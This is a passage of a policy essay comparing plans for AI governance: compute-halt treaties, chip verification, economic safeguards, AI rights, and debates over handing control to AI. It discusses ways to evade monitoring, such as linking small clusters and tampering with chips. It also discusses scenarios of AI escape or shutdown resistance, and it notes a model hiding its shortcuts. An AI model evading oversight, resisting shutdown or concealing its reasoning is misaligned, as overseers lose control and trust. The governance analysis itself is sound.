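The ceiling on training is a hundredth of the level at which California's disclosure law applies and a thousandth of the cap Aguirre proposes. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is over the ceiling, so a company could keep running it but couldn't train another model like it. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

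The research ban is meant to keep the ceiling effective as training methods steadily improve. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2.

Research is much harder to detect than a data centre, but probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and use ordinary intelligence work. Inspectors would also check that developers used only approved methods in permitted training runs, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done banned research.

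Unlike Baruch, who wanted to abolish the veto, Scher and colleagues effectively give one to both the United States and China, because the council can amend the agreement only by consensus. Neither country could end the halt by formal amendment without the other's consent. The possible conditions for ending the halt include a years-long record of success in alignment research, agreement among experts that the methods work on superintelligence, and a single, globally monitored project to build it. The proposal names who would judge whether the conditions are met, but those judges would have to write much of the standard themselves.

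The agreement eventually has to cover the whole world. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China stopped, developers elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join under pressure from the two powers, in return for security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

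### The six stages

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for this agreement yet, so they describe how governments might work up to it. They call the sequence a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation.

| Stage | What governments do | What this makes possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. First transparency measures | The United States and China rule out certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI-driven cyberattacks. They start tracking chips. | Officials learn where the hardware is, and engineers begin work on verification |
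| 2. Regular communication | The two countries exchange confidential reports every year on important AI systems and data centres, and announce large training runs in advance. | Each side can check the other's reports against its own intelligence, and is less likely to mistake a training run for preparation for an attack |
| 3. Commitments and trials | They negotiate limits on training, chips and research, and test ways to verify how chips are used. | Both find out whether inspection works before their security depends on it |
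| 4. The agreement | The full set of rules takes effect. | Researchers and governments gain time |
| 5. Solving the problems | Countries work on alignment, misuse, unemployment and concentration of power. | The council may have grounds to lift the limits |
| 6. Superintelligence | Countries put the solutions into practice and keep their safety institutions. | People can build superintelligence safely, if the solutions work |

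This order avoids Baruch's most obvious mistake because, in the second stage, both countries disclose the same kinds of information at about the same time. They can keep their model weights and algorithms secret. Satellites can already see the largest data centres, so an honest list of sites would reveal less than a list of Soviet uranium mines would have in 1946. The list would still help anyone planning an attack, which matters if the two countries are also threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

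The stages are very unequal, though. A government gives up little in the first three, then has to stop all its frontier training in the fourth. It might join the early stages mainly to learn about its rival, which is what Wallace thought his own government was doing. A joint pause of perhaps three months in the largest training runs could serve as a step between the trials and the full agreement. Either country could resume if the other cheated, and inspectors would get practice with a real restriction.

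Scher and colleagues also name no date or event that would end a stage. Their list of measures for governments to take now is more practical, and includes hotlines between American and Chinese officials, research on chips that can report how people are using them, and pilot projects in verification. Most of these take a long time to set up and would also be useful under a weaker agreement. ControlAI likewise leaves its main international institutions until after countries have passed their own laws.

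### Finding the chips

The agreement works only if inspectors know where the chips are. Scher and colleagues give a timetable for locating them, starting on the day the agreement takes effect. The figures are based on an H100 performing about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so *n* of them would reach the training ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in about 10⁹ / *n* seconds.

| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Under monitoring by |
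| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

For all but the largest clusters, the deadline falls at about the time a forbidden training run started on the first day could finish. A cluster of 100,000 chips could finish such a run within hours, so inspectors would have to be on site when the agreement took effect. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to locate every cluster above 1,000 chips, train inspectors and prepare secure buildings beforehand.

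Large data centres are easy to find. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts, excluding cooling. Power lines, substations and waste heat show up in satellite images. A government could try to hide the chips somewhere that already uses a lot of electricity, so Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting aluminium smelters as well.

Finding small clusters takes more patient work. Officials would compare sales records with owners' declarations, interview technicians, buy up old chips and pose as buyers on the black market. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China already. That wide range shows how far officials are from a reliable count. It also explains why the researchers don't want to track only new chips. New production may soon dwarf the existing stock, but the danger depends on the number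 of hidden chips, not their share of the total.

### The price of the agreement

Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would deprive people of useful AI, end the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and cost companies and investors money. It would also let governments control computing power and track researchers, and they could abuse these new powers. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse for freedom, because between one and ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. Like the defence of the powers in Plan A, this reply will persuade only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon.

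Another objection is that the plan leaves the chips in working order. A country that broke the agreement could quickly start training again, whereas rebuilding a destroyed chip industry might take it a decade or more. Scher and colleagues would keep the chips so that people can go on using today's AI. They rely on inspectors to notice a violation and on other countries to act fast.

The terms for leaving are supposed to help, since a country has to give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment before it goes. But North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, and the United States or China would be much harder to coerce. Scher and colleagues mention stronger guarantees, such as off-switches that let each power permanently shut down the other's clusters. An off-switch would discourage cheating,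 but someone could also use it in a crisis unrelated to AI.

Scher and colleagues also doubt that AI can be trusted to finish the alignment research during a short halt. They say a five-year halt might greatly reduce the danger, but governments should prepare for a longer one because nobody knows how hard alignment is.

Scher and colleagues wanted the halt in their draft agreement to begin before anyone trained an AI that could substantially automate AI research. If such an AI already exists, they say, governments have to control how people run it as well as what they train, and that requires more invasive inspection. AI is already helping to build its successors, so an agreement signed now would probably need rules on which work the monitored chips may do, which the draft covers in much less detail than training.

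### Four institutions

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield, by contrast, wants frontier training to continue under supervision. He proposes four institutions, modelled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits the spread of nuclear weapons.

| Institution | Steps | What it needs from the others |
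| --- | --- | --- |
| Domestic regulation | Risk assessments before training, better security, audits of data centres, power to hold back a release | Very little, though control over chip sales makes the rules easier to enforce |
| International AI agency | Joint testing, shared standards, monitoring, trial inspections | National rules to harmonise, and access to chips as a reward for joining |
| Secure Chips Agreement | A registry of chips, random audits, security features on the chips, no advanced chips for countries that don't comply | For the last step, the agency's verdict on who complies |
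| US-led allied partnership | A pilot project, larger ones if it succeeds, absorption of private projects, agreements with adversaries | First claim on new chips, and possibly the agency's oversight |

The agency and the chip agreement depend on each other. Countries have more reason to accept inspections if they would otherwise lose access to chips, and chip suppliers need the agency to tell them which countries have passed. Belfield avoids a deadlock by proposing early steps that are useful by themselves. The United States and its allies could introduce a registry and audits just to enforce their existing export controls, and decide later whether to link them to an international agency. Nuclear institutions also developed in stages. The IAEA was founded in 1957, the NPT followed about a decade later, and governments agreed on the model for today's inspections only in the early 1970s.

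Access to chips also helps with the problem of the last step. New generations make old chips obsolete within a few years, so a country that leaves the agreement keeps losing out as newer chips are released. This means *V* in the earlier inequality doesn't fall to zero once every institution is in place. But access loses its value as a reward for any country that learns to make its own advanced chips, and export controls give China a strong reason to try.

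The partnership is the easiest of the four to leave out, because the other three could supervise either several private developers or one joint project. Belfield includes it because he thinks a group of democracies would be more legitimate and less likely to misuse AI than a company or a single government. He compares it to the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which allies shared the cost and the United States stayed in charge. He notes that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

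China would probably remain outside both the agency and the partnership. Belfield attributes this to rivalry with the United States, Chinese anger over export controls and Western fear of espionage. He hopes the allies would reassure China by sharing risk assessments, and argues that it would be hard to prepare a surprise attack secretly within a joint project. But the partnership would leave agreements with adversaries until its final step, after the allies had secured a clear lead. To Beijing, this would look much like the sequence the United States proposed in 1946, in which the stronger side kept building while asking the weaker one for trust. A Chinese government that believed superintelligence was near might prefer to sabotage the project.

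### What chips can and can't verify

MIRI and Belfield disagree about whether frontier training should continue, but their proposals rely on the same hardware. Belfield points out that each controlled good used in nuclear work has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while only one to three companies handle many of the steps in making AI chips. Reports from six companies would be enough to start a registry.

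Inspectors can also check a chip's location remotely by sending it a coded challenge that only that chip can answer and measuring how long the reply takes. Light travels about 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds, and the signal must go both ways, so a chip that answers in 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. A similar challenge can test whether a chip is busy without revealing what it is working on. These checks ease the old conflict between inspection and secrecy but don't remove it. A government with good engineers might be able to tamper with the chips, so inspectors would still have to visit some sites to look for signs of tampering.

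Zaidi and Dafoe thought verification would be harder for AI than for nuclear weapons, and they may still be right. A data centre is easier to find than a small uranium plant, but inspectors can't tell from outside whether the centre is training a forbidden model.

Someone could also link many small clusters over the internet. Fifty clusters of 16 H100s, each too small to need registration on its own, would have 800 chips in total and could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 14 days if linking them caused no slowdown. In one experiment that Belfield cites, distributing the training of a small model made it 1.7 to 2.3 times slower. With the same slowdown, the fifty clusters would need 25 to 33 days. The linked network would break MIRI's rules, but inspectors would have to detect it before they could enforce them.

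Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less effective if developers learn to train frontier models with less computing power or in scattered data centres. He expected the largest training runs to reach about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. Anthropic has since advanced the frontier with far less computing power. The biggest projects may still grow as he predicted, but monitoring only those projects will miss a growing share of important AI development.

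### The official steps of 2026

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The text has no deadlines or common limits on risk. Each signatory can decide when testing is appropriate, so the promise to share alerts is more useful. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

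Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave a speech asking countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The deadline is more than the Paris Call offers, but a Secretary-General can't compel governments to meet it. A year is also very short compared with how long the nuclear institutions took to develop.

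Britain has proposed a compact for the G20, a group of large economies. The United States and China both belong to it, so it is a better place than Paris to seek their signatures, which matter most. For now, the compact is only a proposal and binds nobody. Even the declarations that G20 leaders adopt are normally political promises rather than treaties.

All three belong to the first stage of MIRI's ladder, but none completes it, because that stage begins with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders. The nearest thing to one is an older agreement, made by the two countries in 2024, to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons. To reach the second stage, they would have to start telling each other every year what their most important AI systems can do and where the data centres are.

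## Setting ethical standards and deciding what may be handed to AI

Even a perfect treaty, with inspectors counting chips, would not settle what people may do with those chips, who has to agree to more powerful AI, who bears the burdens, or which decisions stay with people. A roadmap can address these ethical questions through principles, legal duties or gates (conditions that must be met before the next stage begins).

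Suppose a government wants AI to decide claims for disability benefits. The principle might be that claimants deserve a fair hearing. A legal duty could require the benefits office to give every rejected claimant a written reason and the right to appeal to a person. A gate could limit AI to advising caseworkers until a trial showed that they catch at least nine in ten of the errors testers plant in its recommendations. China began to move from principles to duties when it followed its 2021 norms with trial rules for ethics reviews.

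When ethical standards are set last, the people they are meant to protect have less bargaining power. Workers, for example, can negotiate a share of the gains from AI while their employer still needs them. Late standards also tend to approve whatever companies already do. Early standards can be wrong, and a badly chosen condition for deployment could keep a useful medical system from patients for years. But that mistake is usually easier to correct than the failure to establish a right while people could still defend it.

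### Who consents

The 2025 statement on superintelligence proposed a ban that would not be lifted without public support. In its 2023 proposal, OpenAI said that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits of AI, but that it didn't yet know how to arrange this.

Procedures already exist for smaller decisions. A company usually needs a local permit to build a data centre, and the neighbours can object. A Reuters/Ipsos survey cited by Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, found that 57 percent of Americans oppose having a data centre in their community. The neighbours have no comparable say over the model the company trains there.

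An opinion poll would be quick, but its result depends on the wording and can change within weeks. A referendum would have more authority, though an American one would leave out about 96 percent of the world's people. Within one country, the most practical method is probably a vote in the legislature at each gate, held some months after evaluators publish their findings. Foreigners and future generations would still have no vote.

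Some philosophers would wait much longer before making any irreversible choice. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (Stocker, 2020) quotes a research agenda that describes a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which humanity works out what is ultimately of value before deciding on something like settling other star systems. *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) cites other proposed lengths, including Toby Ord's "centuries (or more)" and William MacAskill's suggestion of perhaps a million years.

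The argument for waiting is that a moral mistake could become permanent, while a delay would sacrifice comparatively little. If civilisation could last a billion years, 10,000 years of reflection would take up a hundred-thousandth of that time.

Hanson objects that preventing irreversible change for centuries would require someone to control nearly everything people do. They would get used to a static world and might come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever. Stocker doubts that humanity could first remove the risks of extinction and terrible suffering, as the plan requires, or keep the reflection going for 10,000 years without harming people. He also suspects that moral philosophy depends on real situations, so a world that had suspended ordinary life might be a poor place to do it.

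These objections are strong against a general freeze, but Hanson grants that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. A roadmap could do this by requiring, say, a ten-year wait and two separate votes before anyone gives an AI system permanent authority.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher's comparison of four possible futures, puts the long reflection under the heading "What happens next?", after the world has dealt with the immediate danger. That order is understandable, since humanity has to survive to reflect at all. But whoever controls AI by then will largely decide who takes part in the reflection, so a plan has to protect wide participation much earlier.

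### Who bears the losses

People are more likely to accept advanced AI if they know what will happen to them when it takes their job. In June, Anthropic (2026) published an *Economic Policy Framework* for the United States that ties government help to the unemployment rate.

| Level | Trigger | Main measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foundation | None, start now | Better statistics on AI and jobs, a government unit to interpret them, modern systems for paying benefits |
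| Tier 1 | About 5% unemployment | Wage insurance, tax credits for firms that retain workers, training, savings accounts that give everyone a stake in growth |
| Tier 2 | About 10% unemployment | Longer unemployment insurance, payments for people who have exhausted it, rules that slow the loss of jobs |
| Tier 3 | Unemployment above "historical peaks" | Long-term income support, possibly including a basic income, and new taxes to pay for it |

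Measurement comes first because the later steps depend on it. Payment systems also take a long time to set up. During the pandemic, many American states needed months to add emergency extensions of unemployment insurance to their old computer systems.

Wage insurance tops up the income of people who lose a job and take one that pays less. Anthropic cites American evidence that it gets people back to work and pays for itself through lower benefit spending and higher tax receipts, but results from Canada and Germany are less encouraging. Tax credits for retaining workers can preserve jobs during an economic shock, but they can prop up unproductive firms.

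The savings accounts have to start before the damage is visible. At a return of 7 percent a year, $1,000 grows to about $3,870 in 20 years but only about $1,400 in five. Anthropic concedes that the accounts can't make up for permanent job losses that come soon.

American unemployment was 4.3 percent when the framework came out (Fortune, 2026), so the country was already close to the first tier. The top tier has no number, only the phrase "historical peaks", which could mean the almost 15 percent reached in April 2020 or the roughly 25 percent reached in 1933. In a labour force of around 170 million, the difference is 17 million people. An official could use either figure in good faith, and the choice would determine whether those people got long-term support or another temporary extension.

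Anthropic also wants governments to watch wages, underemployment, labour's share of national income and the share of people in the labour force. It gives no thresholds for these measures, though they may reveal losses that the unemployment rate misses. For example, if a town has 95 people in work and five looking for it, and five workers lose their jobs to AI and give up searching, unemployment rises only from 5 percent to 5.3 percent (5 out of 95), while employment falls by more than 5 percent. Young people who never find a first job and stop looking aren't counted as unemployed either, and Anthropic says the early evidence of harm concerns entry-level workers.

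A legislature could fill this gap with a second trigger, such as a three-percentage-point fall in the share of working-age adults who have a job. It would also have to say what happens when that threshold is reached. The framework is most specific about unemployment insurance, which Anthropic thinks should perhaps be extended automatically and in every state at once. The existing programme extends benefits late and unevenly, so Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency laws to supplement it.

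Moving to a later tier can mean dropping earlier measures as well as adding new ones. Wage insurance and retention credits tie people's income to having a job, which helps in a temporary slump but could be counterproductive if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. Anthropic expects to phase out some of the early measures in that case. Ending a popular subsidy is difficult, so the law that creates it should include an expiry date.

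Anthropic is vaguest about the measures that might cost it most. It names a higher capital gains tax and levies on AI use as candidates but isn't ready to recommend any of them. Brookings places the framework among similar proposals from politicians and scholars, including taxes on the tokens that AI systems process and public wealth funds. In the summary that accompanied Amodei's essay, Anthropic committed $200 million to research on such policies, and its *Economic Research* lists the income support displaced workers would need among the fund's priorities. The funding is useful, but it doesn't oblige Anthropic to pay any taxes the research might support.

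### Protections that have to come before the capability

Unemployment usually rises over months, which gives a government some time to respond, but Amodei worries about seizures of power that could happen quickly or in secret. A leader who wants to rule by force needs thousands of soldiers and police officers to cooperate, and some may refuse an unlawful order. With an army of automated drones, the leader would need far fewer people. AI could also infer intimate details of every citizen's life from information already widely available, a possibility nobody had in mind when writing today's privacy laws.

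Amodei suggests four protections:

- Autonomous weapons, and the systems that coordinate them, must respond to courts, legislation and senior human officers. A court or legal panel might hold an off-switch, or developers might train the systems to seek out legitimate authority.
- Governments may not use fully autonomous weapons against their own people, whether through the army or the police.
- Government agencies may no longer buy the data that Americans share with private companies and analyse it in bulk.
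- Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government can use AI at least as capable as the government's.

The ban on domestic weapons is easiest to adopt before any agency depends on them. Once a government has these weapons, the officials who control them can threaten the legislators and judges who would restrain their use. Surveillance also lets officials find out who is organising against them. Even without such threats, the law can move slowly. In 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill to close the data-purchase loophole, but the bill died in the Senate.

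If developers train a drone army to judge which orders are legitimate, its software could end up deciding a constitutional dispute. A court-controlled off-switch would leave that decision to a judge, but the president's officers would have the hardware and might disconnect the switch. A legislature could forbid the armed forces to take delivery until a court order had stopped the weapons in a live trial.

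Amodei does accept autonomous weapons for defence against foreign enemies. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that he said in February that democracies might need them if their adversaries deployed them first. Once a democracy had such drones, only the law and the off-switch would stop its government from using them at home.

Equal access to AI is attractive but poses a problem for the most capable models. If the government prosecutes someone with help from a model that is too dangerous to release, it would have to either let the defendant use that model too or stop using it in that case. The second option seems better, and it would give prosecutors a reason to rely on models the public can use.

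### What people might owe to AI systems

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo, Chalmers and colleagues, 2024) argues that some AI systems could soon matter morally for their own sake. A system might matter because it is conscious and so able to suffer, or because it is a robust agent, with goals of its own and the ability to plan and reflect on them. The paper argues that there is a realistic chance that at least one of these properties is enough for moral importance and that some near-future AI will have it, and that this chance justifies some preparation. It doesn't claim that any AI is conscious.

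"Taking AI Welfare Seriously" recommends that companies acknowledge AI welfare as an issue, start assessing their systems and prepare policies for treating them with appropriate moral concern. A model's statements about its feelings are weak evidence that it has them, because it learned to talk about feelings from human writing. The assessments therefore also have to examine how the system works inside, much as scientists combine several kinds of evidence when they study consciousness in animals.

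The case for acting early uses a calculation similar to the one for false alarms. If the burden of a precaution is a thousandth of the harm it might prevent, the precaution is worth taking even when the chance that the system matters morally is only about 0.1 percent. For example, since August 2025 Anthropic has let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, a precaution that affects very few users.

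The weakness is that nobody knows how large the harm would be. Someone could justify almost any precaution by imagining enough suffering in enough copies of a model. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued in a 2025 essay that there is no evidence that today's systems are conscious, and that developers should avoid building ones that seem to be. He feared that the illusion of consciousness would otherwise lead people to campaign for AI rights. Precautions can also interfere with safety. If a model has interests, reading its thoughts, retraining it or deleting it might wrong it, but developers currently depend on all three for safety. A sensible order starts with research and with precautions that leave human control intact.

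The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make a case for AI rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that doesn't depend on whether AI can suffer. They start from a capable AI whose goals conflict with ours. People have a reason to shut it down before it acts, and it has a reason to disable them first. Invented payoffs illustrate the problem, with the result for people listed before the result for the AI.

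| | AI leaves people alone | AI attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People leave the AI alone | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| People attack the AI | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 point when they could have had 3 if neither attacked. Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which would let people and AIs trade. These rights are much narrower than citizenship and don't include a vote. If trade adds 2 points to each side's result when neither attacks, each side gets 5 points from peace and only 4 from a surprise attack.

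Mutual attack is still stable in the new game, because anyone who expects an attack does better by attacking too. Trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. The gains from trade also have to stay larger than the gains from a surprise attack. As AI systems become stronger, such an attack becomes more profitable for them, and they may need less of what people can sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. But the principle doesn't guarantee that people would earn enough to live on, or that an AI would trade for resources it could take.

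Property rights would also be hard to withdraw. Suppose AIs own 1 percent of all capital, and their holdings grow by 20 percent a year while everyone else's grow by 3 percent. They would own half of all capital in about 30 years, legally and without a public vote. A trial with capped holdings and an expiry date would be a much safer first stage than general rights.

### The argument over handover

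In November 2026, AI companies argued about a more direct transfer of power. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had told a Harvard audience in October that the industry shares a "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he meant that people in the industry think this is inevitable, not that they think it is good. On 18 November, Ball published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), on OpenAI's website, with a note that the views were his own.

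A week later, Mills reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once this can be done safely. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people shouldn't accept a "handover" of society. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei used the same two words on the day the report came out, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. He said that AI must remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should never trade self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished governing from completing tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He thinks AI should often have more freedom in such tasks, partly because it will save lives, according to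 Mills (2026) in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. But he would consider limits where automation eliminates too many jobs or where AI builds its successors without enough supervision.

Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different, and Suleyman agreed. Amodei has a point, since these companies all sell systems that do more and more work by themselves. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that he didn't address his own earlier remarks. Some of those remarks fit his distinction easily. In February he said that people would want to turn "life-critical" cases over to AI, and driving is one. In a 2024 essay, however, he described an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward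 in people. He presented this as one possibility and didn't recommend it, but deciding who gets what is a large part of governing.

Commentators disagree about whether Dario Amodei was sincere in disavowing AI handoverism. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, considers it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and says other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements.

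The distinction matters more for a roadmap than one executive's private views do, but it is hard to apply. A passenger in a self-driving car chooses the destination, and a city can withdraw the cars. An AI that decides whether a disabled person is fit to work is also completing a task, but it uses the power of the state and has to interpret a vague rule.

Delegating many small tasks to AI can also add up to delegating government. Fortunato (2026), in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, points out that each delegation can be rational while people gradually lose effective control and keep only formal authority. An official who has to approve 300 AI decisions in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns against putting people in that position just to absorb the blame, and suggests adding friction to the work so that they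 don't approve everything automatically.

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for better rules in administrative law. Legislatures have long delegated power to agencies that know more than they do and may not share their aims. American agencies generally have to publish proposed rules, consider comments and give reasons that a court can review. The same duties would be useful for AI, but a judge would have to know whether the reasons a system gave had anything to do with its decision. Google's model took shortcuts without mentioning them, which suggests that a judge couldn't assume a system's stated reasons were its real ones.

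### Never, later or only reversibly

Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, argues against handing control to AI, even a benevolent one. She thinks people would live comfortably but no longer choose their civilisation's direction, and she can't see what democracy would then mean or when most of humanity would have consented to the handover. Aguirre expects that if companies continue on their present course, people will either lose control of superintelligence or give it up, so he wants to keep it from being built.

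Mowshowitz replies that opposing handover isn't a plan. In his view, every proposal for building superintelligence and keeping people in charge is either worse than a handover or unstable. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, has suggested keeping control by using AI to monitor AI and keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. He thinks the present course will fail, and he doesn't know a good way to set the cap on progress that his approach needs. If Mowshowitz is right, an author who permanently rules out handover in a roadmap must also choose to halt work on superintelligence.

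Supporters of a later handover argue that people should drive much less once self-driving cars crash less than human drivers do. They also argue that if AI could prevent wars and disasters better than any government, refusing to give it control would be irrational and perhaps unethical. Scott Alexander, as Teslo quotes him, would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Plan A schedules a handover for 2040.

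The comparison with cars is weaker than it seems. A crash rate can show which driver is better because nearly everyone wants fewer crashes, but no statistic can show whether a society should prefer equality to growth. Many of the promised benefits also don't require a handover, since an AI can design a cancer drug without running the health ministry. Finally, Alexander's condition is extremely demanding, and even Anthropic's researchers don't regard their tools for reading a model's thoughts as a primary line of defence.

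One compromise is to hand over to AI only what people can take back. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) proposes keeping people in charge of irreversible decisions, critical resources and the expansion of AI systems. Applying this compromise requires distinguishing between taking a task back from AI and undoing a mistake it has made.

| Work given to AI | Can people undo a mistake? | Can they take the work back? |
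| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing software | Usually | Yes, while programmers still understand the code |
| Driving | Not a fatal crash | Yes, one city at a time |
| Deciding benefit claims | Usually, on appeal | Yes, while the office keeps trained staff |
| Building the next AI model | Not if the model escapes | Only while researchers can follow the work |
| Commanding an army | No | Only if the army obeys whoever withdraws the authority |
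| Setting society's goals | Perhaps never | Only if the AI lets them |

When deciding whether to hand a task to AI, whether people can take the work back matters more than whether every mistake can be undone. Banning AI from tasks where mistakes are irreversible would rule out self-driving cars, which may save many lives. People can also lose the ability to take work back without anyone formally deciding to give it up. Suppose a benefits office lets AI decide claims, stops hiring and loses 10 percent of its remaining trained staff each year. It will have 59 percent of them after five years and 35 percent after ten. If it needs half of them to resume the work, a review after five years would come in time, but one after ten years would be too late.

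*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) defines a reversibility threshold as the point beyond which restoring human expertise would cost so much more than continuing with AI that no institution would choose to do it. The paper also warns that a right of appeal can bring this threshold closer. An office that offers appeals looks accountable and may gain permission to delegate more to AI, even if almost no appeals succeed and AI systems conduct the audits. Legislators could require the office to publish the share of appeals that succeed, keep a minimum number of trained people, and run without AI for a week each year.

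The reserve staff would look wasteful every year that nothing went wrong. A company that paid for them voluntarily would be at a disadvantage against one that didn't, so the law would have to apply to every competitor. Even then, the rule protects people only against systems they can switch off. Handing power to an AI that could resist being switched off is permanent whatever the law says, so the choice is whether to delay doing it or never do it.

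## Testing a plan by writing it out as a scenario: AI 2040

*AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project released on 9 July 2026, sets out the most detailed staged plan published so far, called Plan A. It ends in about 2040 with people handing AI systems the final say over nuclear weapons, after a treaty, a search for the world's AI chips and a huge research programme have all gone well. The AI Futures Project wrote Plan A as a year-by-year story because it thinks a story exposes contradictions that a list of recommendations can hide.

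### How scenario scrutiny works

The group calls its method scenario scrutiny. A planner writes a detailed, plausible history in which governments adopt the plan and it makes the world better, and looks for places where the story stops making sense. In outline:

1. Start from present conditions and put a date on every step.
2. At each step, ask what every government and company would do next if it followed its own interests.
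3. Ask what would happen if an assumption failed. Alignment might be much harder than expected, or the head of an AI company might secretly want to be a dictator.
4. Where the story breaks, change the plan and write it again.

A vague plan fails early when it is written out as a scenario. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives the example of "beating China" to AGI. If the United States won by a year, it would have to decide how to use that year, and sabotage, selling the technology to China and simply enjoying the growth all look like poor options. Strict liability also does badly, because the threat of lawsuits would do little to change the next move of a company that is two months ahead of a Chinese rival and suspects that its best model is misaligned. This is a problem for Aguirre, who wants legislators to start with liability, though AI Futures Project accepts that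 liability could matter more in a scenario about misuse.

Writing out the scenario also changed Plan A. The plan called for the United States and China to agree on a pause before AI could outperform the best programmers, but much of the technology for checking such an agreement didn't exist. AI 2040 therefore includes a crash programme for verification earlier in the story. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers who were still working on that technology in August.

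A coherent story can still be very unlikely. The group compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which is reasonable to require but isn't enough to win the contract. Writing a story in detail can also make its author believe it more, because people tend to think events are likely when they can easily imagine them. Brookings (2020) warns that planners who use only one scenario are more likely to cling to their first estimates.

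By contrast, *AI Scenarios 2030*, from Britain's Government Office for Science, combines six uncertainties into five scenarios and leaves British government policy out of all of them so that officials can test a policy against each. A planner could use both methods, first writing the plan out as a scenario and then checking whether its early steps still make sense in those five scenarios.

AI 2040 leaves a large gap in its test of Plan A. According to Astral Codex Ten, the United States makes only good decisions in the story, while every other country behaves as it naturally would. The scenario therefore tests whether China would sign the deal and whether it would cheat, but not whether an American president would propose the deal or a successor would keep it. Its authors know this assumption is generous. The Japanese site Timewell reports that they give Plan A a 3 to 15 percent chance of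 happening, compared with 25 to 50 percent for Plan D, in which nobody slows the race.

### Plan A step by step

| When | Step | What sets it off | Who decides | Main safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2029 | The United States and China make a deal and pause training | Several alarming advances in AI, and a president willing to negotiate | The two governments | Neither side trains new models until it can check the other |
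| From 2029 | Officials find the chips and move them to audited sites | The deal takes effect | American and Chinese auditors | Monitoring equipment, and the threat of destroying data centres |
| 2030 | Training resumes and companies publish their research | Both sides are confident that nobody can steal model weights | The Consortium, made up of the countries in the deal | Anyone can examine the methods and the evidence |
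| Early 2030s | The limit on capability rises in steps | Both countries judge the next level safe | The Consortium | The same limit applies in both countries |
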